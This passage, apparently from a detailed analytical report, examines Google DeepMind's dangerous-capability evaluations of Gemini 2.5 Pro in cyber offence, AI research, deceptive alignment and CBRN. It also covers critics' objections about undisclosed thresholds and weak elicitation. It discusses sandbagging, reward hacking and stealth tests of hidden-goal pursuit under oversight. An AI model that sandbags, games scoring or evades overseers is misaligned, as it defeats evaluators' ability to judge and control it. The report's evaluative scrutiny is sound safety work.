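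Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often do a poor job of eliciting their models' capabilities, and his examples suggest how much they can miss. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised the score from 5 to 100 per cent. Google's RE-Bench score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he chose these cases to make his point, so they do not show the typical size of the gap, but they do show that it can exceed any buffer a company is likely to have allowed. The Google example also shows that a threshold means little without its scoring method, since the same model can fall above or below it depending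 on how testers count its attempts.

Publishing thresholds would not be enough. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly did not explain what they meant. He called at least two of them absurd. He asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and state what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". Better elicitation and firmer accountability would take more effort.

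In a follow-up comment on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wondered whether such tests matter much, because he did not expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. Google reported that it responded to the cyber alert by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards, which is some evidence against his view. But only Google can confirm that it would have acted differently without the alert.

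In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raised the same question about Google's safety case, its published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They noted the model card's assumption that a result below the alert threshold also covers later models. The safety case depends on a model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, but some of these also make a product more useful, so Google would be working to improve them. The reviewers concluded that the safety case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also objected that Google had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, causing testers to miss more of its capability.

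### The case for keeping thresholds private

In the model card and the technical report, Google calls its alert thresholds "internal" but does not explain why it keeps them internal. Shah came closest to an explanation in the interview with 80,000 Hours, although he was answering criticism of the safety report for a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, and did not discuss the Gemini 2.5 thresholds. He described such a report as mainly a formal statement that Google had judged the model safe, and said it was "less about providing enough details that people can independently check our work". His reasons, and others that Google's defenders could offer, make a serious case for keeping the thresholds internal.

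Shah said that much of the information in CBRN testing is dangerous to share, and that many outside evaluators probably protect information less well than Google does. A detailed threshold for biological risk might list the steps at which an attacker usually fails and how much a model helps with each, which is a good reason to withhold it. That reason applies much less to a threshold score on a public test. RE-Bench is public, and Google has published its deceptive alignment tests and one of its sets of cyber challenges. Publishing thresholds for these tests would reveal only the score at which Google becomes concerned.

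A developer that knows the pass mark may game it by training a model to stay under it, or by ending elicitation once the score looks comfortable. Google guards against a similar risk in its content-safety tests by withholding the prompts from the model team to prevent overfitting. But a threshold reveals no test questions, and the people best placed to game it work at Google and would know it even if the public did not. Publication could still increase the temptation, because exceeding a public threshold would make headlines. Shah made a broader version of this point when he said that pressure applied against a written rule "will always get around the rule".

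Some findings rest on expert judgement rather than a single score. For CBRN, Google relied on experts who graded the model's answers to open questions, and Shah doubted that a figure such as 10 out of 12 hacking challenges means much on its own. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described its early warning tests as the core of broader "holistic assessments" of risk. Such judgement may be better than a mechanical rule, but experts can still describe what would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

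The science of testing is immature, and tests change quickly. Shah explained that Google sometimes considers a test good enough to base a decision on before it is stable enough to publish, and that every later change would require a section explaining why the old and new results are not comparable. He acknowledged that as staff learn more about a threat, they improve the tests and revise what they consider dangerous, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from "the goalposts are changing". This is an argument for publishing provisional thresholds with dates, because a record of each change and the reason for it would help readers tell the difference.

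Shah would prefer outside auditors who see the test examples and how Google graded them. He thinks the examples and grading matter far more than the scores for judging whether a test supports Google's conclusion. He also named AI Lab Watch as his favourite safety scorecard. Barrett and colleagues propose something similar to outside audits for information that a company has good reason to restrict. The company would state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Their own review took six people about four person-months, with little help from Google, so the effort is modest for a company of Google's size, though the time could delay a release.

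Such an audit would answer much of the objection without making anything hazardous public, but Google's documents do not describe one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Gemini 2.5*, outside groups designed their tests independently of Google and had no access to the model's internal workings. They sent their findings to Google, whose experts rated the severity of the outputs and noted whether any crossed a CCL. The outside groups could find problems that Google had missed, but the report does not mention anyone outside the company checking Google's thresholds or the size of its buffer.

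The objection is therefore weakest where publishing a threshold would expose sensitive biological detail, and confidential review is a better remedy there than publication. It remains strong for the public tests, whose thresholds Google could publish at little risk, and for the general assumptions behind the inference. Google could state how often it tests, how much improvement it expects between tests and how much it allows for imperfect elicitation without helping an attacker.

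## Cyberattack capability and the alert threshold that was reached

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for only one critical capability level (CCL), cyber uplift 1, which covers models that make high-impact cyberattacks much cheaper. Google reported in spring 2025 that the model had not reached the CCL itself. It repeated both findings for the general release in June and for Deep Think in August, although the underlying scores had changed.

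### Two sets of hacking challenges

Google tested cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model works as an agent and tries to find hidden information, the "flag", in a simulated computer system. Google rated a challenge easy if a college student could solve it, medium if it took a graduate student and hard if it took an experienced cybersecurity professional.

The autonomous cyber offence suite is the older of Google's two collections. It has 76 easy challenges from InterCode-CTF, a public set at high-school level, 13 medium ones of Google's own, and 13 hard ones from Hack the Box, a commercial training platform. The suite used to include 81 InterCode-CTF challenges, but Google removed five that need internet access, which it does not allow during these tests.

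Google uses this suite only to judge cyber autonomy 1, the CCL for drastically cheaper attacks on weakly defended organisations, for example through full automation. A model that fails at the separate tasks cannot automate a whole attack. But it might still give a human attacker uplift, because the suite does not cover every phase of an attack and the model could save the attacker time on the missing phases.

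The key skills benchmark is meant to fill that gap. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind built it. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. To find the phases that act as bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks without AI. Any phase that took at least 10 per cent of the total counted as a bottleneck.

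The researchers then picked 50 challenges that test the skills needed at those points from the security company Pattern Labs' private library. Because the challenges are not public, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Two of the 50 only check whether a model can follow basic instructions. Google counts the other 48 in its results (8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard), which is why the May card lists 50 challenges and later documents list 48.

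Google treats the benchmark as a proxy for uplift, reasoning that automating even part of these skills could reduce the resources a sophisticated attack requires.

### The scores

The table shows how many challenges each version solved, as reported in the 9 May card, the June technical report and the Deep Think card.

| Version | Key skills, easy | Key skills, medium | Key skills, hard | Autonomous suite, easy | Autonomous suite, medium | Autonomous suite, hard |
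|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental 03-25 | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 | 75/76 | 10/13 | 1/13 |
| Preview 05-06 | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| June general release | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 |
| Deep Think (key skills on a revised, harder set) | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 | 73/76 | 13/13 | 3/13 |

By June, Google had concluded in *Gemini 2.5* that the autonomous suite's easy and medium challenges had become too easy and its hard ones were still too difficult, so the suite gave little indication of how the new models compared with the old. Google judged that the model had not reached cyber autonomy 1 because it could not "consistently complete roughly half" of the medium and hard challenges. That description fits both collections, since the model solved 12 of 26 such challenges in the autonomous suite and 20 of 40 in the key skills benchmark.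 Google published no alert threshold for autonomy either, but this verdict is the easier of the two to accept, because a model that fails at most individual professional-level tasks is unlikely to carry out a complete attack alone.

Scores on the key skills benchmark changed more. Across all three difficulties, the March version solved 21 of the 48 challenges, the May version 22 and the June version 27. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, had solved nine, including one hard challenge, when Rodriguez and colleagues tested it. Google wrote in June that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "surprisingly high aptitude at the hard challenges".

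Small differences between versions mean little, however. Between March and May, the easy score fell from six to five while the medium score rose, and Google described the two versions as performing about equally well. With only 12 hard challenges, luck can greatly affect the score. If the challenges are treated as a random sample of professional tasks, a score of 6 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of about 25 to 75 per cent, and 4 out of 12 with a rate of about 14 to 61 per cent.

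The number of attempts matters too, because Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 3 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 26 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and about a 78 per cent chance in 50. On the key skills benchmark in June, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts and the other models between 10 and 30, so part of the new model's lead may come from its extra attempts. Google did not state the number of attempts in the May card. The rise from four hard challenges to six could therefore reflect a better model, more attempts, chance, or a combination.

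Deep Think's score of four hard challenges solved cannot be compared with the six in June, because Google changed a few of the challenges in between to make them more realistic. The changes also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. Google reported that Deep Think did better than the 2.5 Pro models on the revised set. It disclosed the change in a chart caption, but the summary table in the same card gives the new scores without a warning. A reader who compares only the summary tables would conclude that Google's strongest model had become worse at the hardest tasks.

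### An alert with no number attached

Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift 1, and that revisions "in the next few months" might produce a model that reached the CCL. It did not say what the threshold was, which scores had passed it or by how much.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch inferred that the model apparently triggered the alert by solving 4 of the 12 hard key skills challenges. This is a reasonable guess, because Google does not use the autonomous suite to judge uplift, which rules that suite out, and it singles out the hard challenges as representative of real attacks. But the threshold could also depend on the medium challenges, the total or a particular skill.

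Rodriguez and colleagues proposed turning test results into a "cost differential score", estimating how much cheaper a model makes an attack. Google defines the CCL in terms of cost, so such a score would be much closer to it than a count of solved challenges is. Google published no cost score for any Gemini 2.5 model. It also broke down the key skills results only by difficulty, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues had reported results by skill for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks on avoiding detection and about 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Such a breakdown matters for uplift because a model that is excellent at one bottleneck and useless at another helps an attacker differently from one that is mediocre at both.

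Google describes an alert threshold as "specific", so it must have compared the scores with some definite result. From the published figures, an outsider can tell only that the March version's results triggered the alert and that the June version's results, including six hard challenges, were not enough for Google to declare the CCL reached.

### "Struggles" at a third and at a half

In the May card, Google said the model had not reached cyber uplift 1 because it "still struggles with most of our hard challenges". The model had solved 4 of the 12. In June, when the model had solved 6, Google wrote that it "still struggles with many" of them. In August, Google wrote that Deep Think "continues to struggle on our harder challenges". The explanation hardly changed as the score rose from 4 to 6, and Google did not say at what score the explanation would no longer apply.

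The verdict that Gemini 2.5 had not reached Cyber Uplift 1 may well be right. That level requires a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack. In the cost estimates that Rodriguez and colleagues collected for 13 attacks, the costliest of the seven phases took about 36 per cent of the resources on average, the next four about 19, 18, 10 and 8 per cent, and the last two about 10 per cent between them. On these figures, a model that eliminated the cost of the costliest phase would make an attack only about 1.6 times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, the model would have to eliminate nearly all the cost of the five costliest phases, or cut the cost of all seven by nine tenths. Solving half of a set of separate professional tasks, sometimes only once in dozens of attempts, is probably well short of that.

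This calculation is rough. The averages hide large differences between attacks, and the experts assumed an attacker without any AI, while Google measures the CCL against attackers with the AI tools of 2024. Google did not offer the calculation for Gemini 2.5, relying instead on a general statement about hard tasks that is compatible with almost any score short of a perfect one. A low benchmark score can show that a model is too weak to provide a tenfold uplift, but a high score would not prove that it can provide one, since the challenges test skills separately. Google later acted on this view when it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. The model had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges but none of 13 longer and more realistic ones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

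Stein-Perlman's assessment softened over time. Soon after the May card, he wrote that Google claimed the model had no dangerous cyber abilities but had not shown it. By his 9 June review for AI Lab Watch, he had conceded that the results were low enough to suggest safety. He was referring to the scores then available, which showed that the model had solved four hard challenges. Google published the higher June scores eight days later.

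He also objected that Google had not compared the model with people. The difficulty grades partly address this objection, because they link each challenge to a level of human training. But Rodriguez and colleagues assigned the grades using expert judgement and comparison with public tasks, and Google has not reported how many of the hard challenges a professional would solve, or how quickly. Without those figures, it is difficult to tell whether 6 out of 12 would be a mediocre or a good result for a professional.

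### How hard Google tried

Stein-Perlman's other main criticism was about elicitation. He thought the cyber tests themselves looked good, but the May card omitted the number of attempts, did not mention tools and did not indicate whether the model could reason step by step before acting. He had heard that Google used at least ten attempts. He expected the model would already do much better with better software around it, and might turn out to have the dangerous abilities that Google had ruled out.

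Results on Google's easy challenges show why he worried. Google DeepMind reported in early 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 29 per cent of InterCode-CTF. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported 95 per cent with OpenAI's models, using ordinary methods such as planning, extra tools and repeated attempts. Part of the gap comes from differences between the models, but the set-up alone had a large effect. GPT-4o solved 30 per cent with a basic set-up and a single attempt, and 83 per cent after the researchers gave it better tools and made it reason before each command. Google noted in the May card that Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores had also increased considerably since it first published them, probably because of further training and better scaffolding.

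In the June report Google answered much of this criticism by describing its set-up, including the tools, the prompts to plan and the 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge. A caption in the same report gives a lower range, 5 to 30 attempts, for the autonomous suite. Using largely the methods of Turtayev and colleagues, Google got the model to solve almost all the easy challenges. Nobody outside Google can tell how much capability those methods missed on the hard ones. Google called its set-up "simple", and the easy set still lacked the five challenges that need internet access, so the model was evidently still banned from going online, a limit that a real attacker would not face.

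The Deep Think card adds that cybersecurity experts review the test results and decide whether the model has reached the CCL, drawing on its scores and on records of individual attempts. This is better than relying on the solve rate alone, because an expert who follows an attempt step by step can see whether the model never understood the problem or came close and failed through a trivial error, which better software might fix. The procedure would also explain why Google has no single score for the CCL to publish, but not why it withheld the alert threshold. Google also did not identify the experts, say whether they worked for the company or summarise what they had found in the records.

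Google staff had also examined records for the May card, but to look for faults in the tests and signs of cheating. With help from AI, they checked at least one attempt from each collection in the autonomous suite and found no error that they thought would invalidate the results. Google did not list the key skills benchmark, on which the uplift verdict depends, among the cyber tests it had checked in this way.

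Outside testers provided a further, limited check on the model. Working in simulated company networks, they tested whether it improved an attacker's skills and whether it sped up repetitive work enough to allow more attacks. According to *Gemini 2.5*, they found the model capable at cybersecurity tasks and much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with Google's own tests. For Deep Think, the interim results showed cyber abilities similar to those of earlier models. Google published no scores from either round. The comparison with older models shows that capability was rising, but not how close it had come to a tenfold cut in cost.

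### The response plan

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* calls for a risk assessment and then a response plan after an alert. In the May card, Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on mitigations. It said that the mitigation work had already accelerated and that the whole plan was being put in place. The June report repeated the two measures, still described the plan as under way, and added that no model had reached the CCL in the additional tests. In August, Google reported that it had "deployed mitigations" and was continuing to test at a higher frequency.

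The published scores partly support Google's promise of more frequent testing. Google ran the key skills benchmark on four versions between March and August, and cyber was the only risk domain it tested again on Preview 05-06. But Google said it ran the full set of tests in June because the model had improved markedly over Gemini 2.0 Pro, and in August because Deep Think differed so much from earlier models. It would presumably have run both rounds without an alert. Google has not stated how often it tested before the alert or how often it tests now, so readers cannot measure the increase.

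Even less is known about the mitigations. In the CBRN section of the Deep Think card, Google stated that its protection of model weights already met RAND security level 2. The framework recommends the same level for cyber uplift 1, so the protection against theft that a model at this CCL would need was apparently in place by August. Google did not say what safeguards it had added against misuse by ordinary users, such as training the model to refuse more cyber requests, adding filters or monitoring accounts more closely, and it published no test of whether the new measures work.

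Some secrecy is reasonable here, since a detailed account of a filter would help people get around it. But the same card describes Google's CBRN safeguards without giving much away. It lists measures such as blocking dangerous answers and disabling abusive accounts, and outlines how Google monitored use and tested its defences. A similar description for cyber risk would have revealed no more to attackers than the CBRN one did.

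Google also left out the assessment that is supposed to come between the alert and the plan. It reported its conclusion that the CCL had not been reached but might be soon, without estimating how close it was. It did not say which of its governance bodies had approved the plan, whether outside experts had contributed to it, or what later test result would lead it to hold back a release.

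## AI research and deceptive alignment scores

Google used a single public benchmark, RE-Bench, to test how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could do AI research. It judged from the result whether the model had reached two critical capability levels (CCLs), machine learning research autonomy 1 (full automation of AI research) and machine learning research uplift 1 (a substantial speed-up of AI progress, for example to twice the earlier pace). The framework recommends stronger security for both levels than the RAND level 2 that Google reported in the Deep Think card, so a wrong judgment could leave a model's weights poorly protected.

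### How RE-Bench produces a score

METR's benchmark consists of seven machine learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. In one, the AI must speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting model. In another, it must build a language model without basic operations such as division and exponentiation, which rules out the standard designs. Google ran five of the tasks and left out two that need internet access.

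Results on these tasks come in different units, so METR converts them to a common scale:

normalised score = (*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ)

Here *y* is the model's result, and *y*ₛ is the starting score, the result of a valid but poor solution that the model receives as an example. The reference score, *y*ᵣ, is the result of a good solution written by the task's designer. As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting program runs in 300 seconds and the reference solution in 180. A model that cuts the time to 210 seconds achieves three quarters of the designer's improvement, so it scores (210 − 300) / (180 − 300) = 0.75.

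Scores can exceed 1. On the same invented task, a program that ran in 150 seconds would score 1.25. Shortly before his June review for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that 100 per cent corresponds only "very roughly" to expert human performance and that the maximum score is much higher.

The score also depends on how testers combine attempts. Under METR's method, the model has 32 hours for each task, which it can divide into many short runs or fewer long ones, and only the best run counts. For the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google tried both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. To estimate the typical best score, it made more runs than the 32 hours allowed, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 or 16 from them, and took the highest score in each sample. For one task, Google used the average score instead, because the model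 cannot see its own score and so could not select its best run.

### From 0.15 to 0.73

AI Lab Watch recorded a score of about 0.15 for the March version. In the 9 May card, the same model scored 0.73 because METR's method gives it credit for many attempts instead of one.

| Document | Version | RE-Bench result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, before the correction | Experimental 03-25 | About 0.15 | One attempt |
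| Model card, 9 May | Experimental 03-25 | 0.73 | METR's method, with many attempts |
| Technical report, June | June general release | 50% to 125% of the reference solutions | Best runs |
| Deep Think card, 1 August | Deep Think | 0.96 | METR's method, with many attempts |

A single model can earn both scores. Suppose, for illustration, that it scores 0.75 on one run in 20 and 0.12 on the rest. Its average is about 0.15, but the best of 43 independent runs would average about 0.68, because the chance that at least one of them scores 0.75 is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴³).

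Stein-Perlman preferred the higher figure because people who use a model for real work can often try several times or easily pick the best of several outputs. This argument is good for tasks like those in RE-Bench, where a program can measure success immediately, but weaker for research where nobody knows for months which idea was best. Google's exception for the task with a hidden score reflects the same problem. The typical run also matters for the autonomy CCL, which requires a competitive cost, because a company has to pay for failed runs too.

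In the 9 May card, Google corrected the summary table and the chart but apparently not the text around them. The table gives a score of 0.73, but in the text Google still puts the model's average at "roughly 10-30%" of human expert performance, a range that includes the old score but not the new one. Google also calls the model "far from matching human performance" there and cites its "poor median performance" as evidence that it could not greatly speed up research. Both figures may be accurate, since a model can do badly on a typical run and well on its best one. But Google did not explain that they measured different things, and it based its verdicts on the lower one.

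The verdict on autonomy did not depend entirely on that figure. Google also pointed out that RE-Bench covers only some of the skills a model would need to automate AI research, which remains true at a score of 0.73. Google's score had risen almost fivefold, yet it still found that the March version was below the alert threshold. Google did not say whether the threshold had been above 0.73 on METR's scale all along or whether it had adjusted the threshold to the new scoring method.

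Taking the best of many runs also creates a risk of error, because the score can come from a run in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which testers call reward hacking. For the May card, Google's staff examined the best, median and worst runs and checked that the best one had used a plausible approach. They made similar checks for Deep Think, with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no evidence of invalid results.

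In one impressive run on the task that forbids division and exponentiation, Gemini 2.5 Pro borrowed ideas from MLP-Mixer, a published design that does not rely on those operations in the same way as standard models. Google called this a "non-trivial insight" and attributed it to the model's wide knowledge of the research literature. Such knowledge could help a human researcher even if the model could not complete a whole project alone.

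### An alert threshold above human performance

Google described its alert threshold for autonomy more fully in its June technical report, explaining that it is "a specific average score over all challenges" and that it had set this score above human performance. This partly addressed Stein-Perlman's objection eight days earlier that thresholds were undisclosed, but Google still did not give the number.

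Google set the bar so high because RE-Bench tasks are unusually easy for AI systems. The designers chose tasks where a human expert can make significant progress in eight hours and a newcomer can start with little background. Real research involves large bodies of code, months of work and choices about which questions to pursue. A model could therefore beat experts on RE-Bench long before it could do their jobs, so an alert at human level might come much too early. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and a threshold above human performance on short tasks can still be well below the CCL, which requires a model to do the whole of AI research.

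Under the disclosed threshold, a model could match human experts on average without triggering an alert. It could also beat them on individual tasks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on two, if weaker results elsewhere kept its average down. Readers of the May card could not have known this, because Google justified its verdict there by saying that the model was far from human performance. By June the gap had shrunk, and Google justified the same verdict by explaining that human performance was not the threshold. Google may have held that view from the start, but it published the explanation only after the scores had risen.

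Google did not state the June model's average in the text or the summary table. Because the threshold is an average, readers cannot tell how close the model came to it. Google gave only the range for the best runs, 50 to 125 per cent. If the two cases in which the model beat the human solution were two of the five tasks, the average must lie between about 75 and 100 per cent. The lowest possible average comes from one task at 125 per cent, one barely above 100 and three at 50. The highest comes from two at 125 per cent, two at 100 and one at 50.

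Deep Think's score of 0.96 is more informative because Google wrote that it "falls short of our alert threshold", so the threshold must be higher than 0.96. Nothing Google published puts an upper limit on it. The reported average rose by 0.23 between the March version and Deep Think. Another rise of that size would cross a threshold of 1.10 but leave the model far below one of 1.50. Google described Deep Think as broadly similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro on this benchmark, better on some tasks and worse on others, which suggests that much of the rise had already happened by June.

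It is also unclear which humans Google meant. The June summary called the baseline "the best expert-written solutions", but Google's description of the scoring formula refers to a good-quality solution by each task's author. In May, Google said the model sometimes matched or exceeded the reference solution while remaining "some distance from human experts", so the experts had evidently done better than the reference solution on at least some tasks. A score of 125 per cent therefore does not mean that the model was a quarter better than the best human, and a threshold "higher than the human performance" could mean above 1 or above whatever the experts scored.

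To publish the threshold, Google would therefore also need to state whether the threshold applies to the 45-minute or the two-hour runs, how Google averages the tasks, and which human result the threshold exceeds. Google DeepMind later changed the basis of its AI research thresholds in version 3.0 of the framework, but the June explanation is the one that applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Ruling out uplift without a test

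Google had no dedicated test for machine learning research uplift 1. In the text of all three documents, it answered "Likely no" to whether the model had reached this CCL. In the summary tables it wrote "CCL not reached", the same words it used for levels it had tested directly, so a reader who looked only at the tables would miss the uncertainty.

In the May card, Google argued that a model that did poorly on RE-Bench compared with experts probably could not automate or greatly speed up any significant part of the research process. It called this an inability argument. In June, Google argued instead that because the model was below the alert threshold for autonomy, it probably could not provide much uplift either. In August, it made the same inference for Deep Think and called the conclusion "highly likely".

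The June version of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Google set the autonomy threshold above human performance, so a model can fall below it while matching human experts on tasks that take hours. Such a model might be very useful to a researcher who can give it a series of short tasks and check the results. Google discounts RE-Bench because real research has a longer horizon and needs more context, which explains why a model cannot replace the researcher but does not show that it cannot save the researcher a great deal of time.

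Google had rejected this kind of inference in cybersecurity, where it did not use the autonomous suite to judge uplift. Like that suite, RE-Bench covers only part of the work, by Google's description, and a model could still help people with the rest. Google did not explain why failing to reach the autonomy threshold rules out uplift in AI research but not in cybersecurity.

Google could defend the difference by pointing to how much the uplift CCL requires. If research labour were the only limit on AI progress, a model would have to do half of that work instantly to double the pace, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. A model that made half the work ten times faster would raise the pace to only about 1.8 times its original rate. Experiments also need computing power, which faster research work does not provide. Gemini 2.5 Pro is unlikely to have had effects on that scale in spring 2025, so Google's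 verdict was probably right, though this calculation supports it better than the RE-Bench scores do.

Google could also have looked for uplift directly. Its definition of the CCL covers a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and Google employs many of the researchers whose work would speed up. Comparing how quickly its teams complete similar projects with and without the model, or even surveying them, would have addressed the CCL more closely than a score on five short tasks. None of the Gemini 2.5 documents reports such evidence.

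### Deceptive alignment

Google disclosed more about its tests for deceptive alignment. Five challenges measure stealth, meaning whether the model can pursue a hidden objective without raising an overseer's suspicion. Eleven measure situational awareness, meaning whether it can work out relevant facts about its own deployment and act on them. Google gave the March version 50 attempts at each challenge and counted two stealth challenges and two situational awareness challenges as solved.

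It also reported that the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness challenges and that its best success rate on the other three was 42 per cent. On the two stealth challenges where it did best, it succeeded in about 44 and 35 per cent of attempts, which Google described as similar to human performance. Google compares stealth results with those of people who attempted the same challenges, and it apparently counts a challenge as solved when the model does about as well as they did. The results for Deep Think fit this reading, since it passed the challenge on which it matched human performance but not the one on which it only came close.

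Deep Think solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google left out a fifth stealth challenge, assuming that Deep Think would solve it because earlier models had. On that assumption, Deep Think solved two of five, the same total as the March version. But it must have failed one of the two challenges that the March version solved, because Google left out only one challenge and Deep Think's one success was on a challenge that the March version had failed. Google did not point this out, and summarised the results by saying that Deep Think "improves over Gemini 2.5 Pro models".

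Google did not state in any of the three documents how many passes would reach the alert threshold or the CCL, so readers still cannot tell from the counts what result would have changed the verdict. Google evidently had an alert threshold, since it wrote that the March version had not reached one. It explained the verdict by saying that the model "does not perform competently enough" on the two sets of challenges. That wording would fit either two or three passes out of eleven, and it does not show whether six would be too many.

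Google's published safety case supplies part of the missing rule. Its central premise is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Under this argument, Google has to show only that the model lacks one of them, so a model that passed every stealth challenge but failed the situational awareness set would still be safe. Google can also dismiss instrumental reasoning level 2 without a separate test, because level 2 is strictly harder to reach than level 1 and a model that falls short of the easier level also falls short of the harder one. The same reasoning does not support the inference about research uplift, since a model that cannot fully automate research may still help with it.

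Google had published the tests and the argument, so outsiders could examine whether the results supported the conclusion. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues found that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably do what these particular challenges require, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

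The reviewers doubted the situational awareness results mainly because nine of the eleven challenges test essentially the same ability. They counted about three distinct tests. A model can also fail for reasons other than a lack of situational awareness, such as poor persistence or clumsiness with software tools. Most of the challenges take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up from memory or from documents its users supply. The reviewers also suggested that Google may have set the pass rate arbitrarily.

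The reviewers judged the stealth evidence uneven. Two of the five challenges supported Google's claim well, because they directly test concealment and a model with strong stealth should have done better on them. The two that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved were weak evidence against the claim, but the reviewers thought they measured stealth poorly, since a good result could also come from persuasiveness, speed or lax oversight. Google had acknowledged that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. This makes a result "similar to human performance" hard to interpret, and one more or one fewer pass could depend on which people Google tested.

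The reviewers also questioned the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. They cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, as a case in which ordinary controls failed without anyone hiding anything. That accident is less relevant to a model that deliberately pursues harmful goals, which is the danger Google's tests address, because such a model would have to avoid being stopped for long enough to act. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research.

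An outside group tested Preview 05-06 for its willingness and ability to deceive users, scheme and sabotage other models. The group found that the model's scheming ability was similar to that of others it had evaluated, and judged the model incapable of causing catastrophic harm when it did scheme. This supports Google's conclusion, although Google published no scores from the group's work. When Google released Deep Think in August, outside testing for deceptive alignment was still under way, and Google relied on its own results to conclude that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

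## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's May and June 2025 results tables give a number for every domain except chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, for which Google relied on a "qualitative assessment". It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) called CBRN uplift 1 or the alert threshold below it. A model reaches that CCL if it makes a poorly resourced actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties.

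In the 9 May card, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages of certain attacks, and that it gave "incremental uplift" over a search of open sources by collecting and completing scattered procedures. Google judged that the model fell short of the CCL because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", the difficult steps on which an attack depends. Google repeated this judgment word for word for the general release in June.

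Google also pointed out that Gemini 2.0 could already supply many of the same concepts, sometimes in reply to a single prompt. This does little to support the verdict, because Google measures the CCL against what an actor could do without any generative AI. Help that Gemini 2.0 already gave therefore still counts towards it. The comparison would be more reassuring if Google had explained how far below the CCL Gemini 2.0 was.

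### The two internal tests

Google gave the model multiple-choice questions, which software can grade, and open-ended questions, which experts graded.

The published multiple-choice results cover six question sets from three outside benchmarks. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, supplied a virology set called VMQA, which tests practical troubleshooting of laboratory procedures. Three sets, on laboratory protocols, cloning and biological sequences, come from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse. The other two, on biology and chemistry, come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests general hazardous knowledge. Google ran each set 100 times and averaged the results, shuffling the answers because a model may favour an option because of its position. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier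 Gemini model on all six sets.

Each open-ended question deals with one step of a longer process. Some are questions a layperson might ask, and others are ones that few people without a PhD and many years of experience could pose or answer. The scenarios vary the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm. Experts judged how accurate, complete and actionable the answers were. They found many answers detailed and accurate, and some, in particular fields, "potentially actionable".

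The table shows that the tests did not cover the four kinds of weapon equally. Its last column covers the outside testing that Google described in June.

| Domain | Published multiple-choice sets | Google's open-ended questions | Outside testing of Preview 05-06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Five | Yes | Experts role-played attackers and wrote plans |
| Chemical | One | No | Experts role-played attackers and wrote plans |
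| Radiological and nuclear | None | Yes | Experts probed the model, without measuring uplift |

Google called the six sets "examples", so it may have other multiple-choice results that it did not publish.

### What multiple-choice scores can rule out

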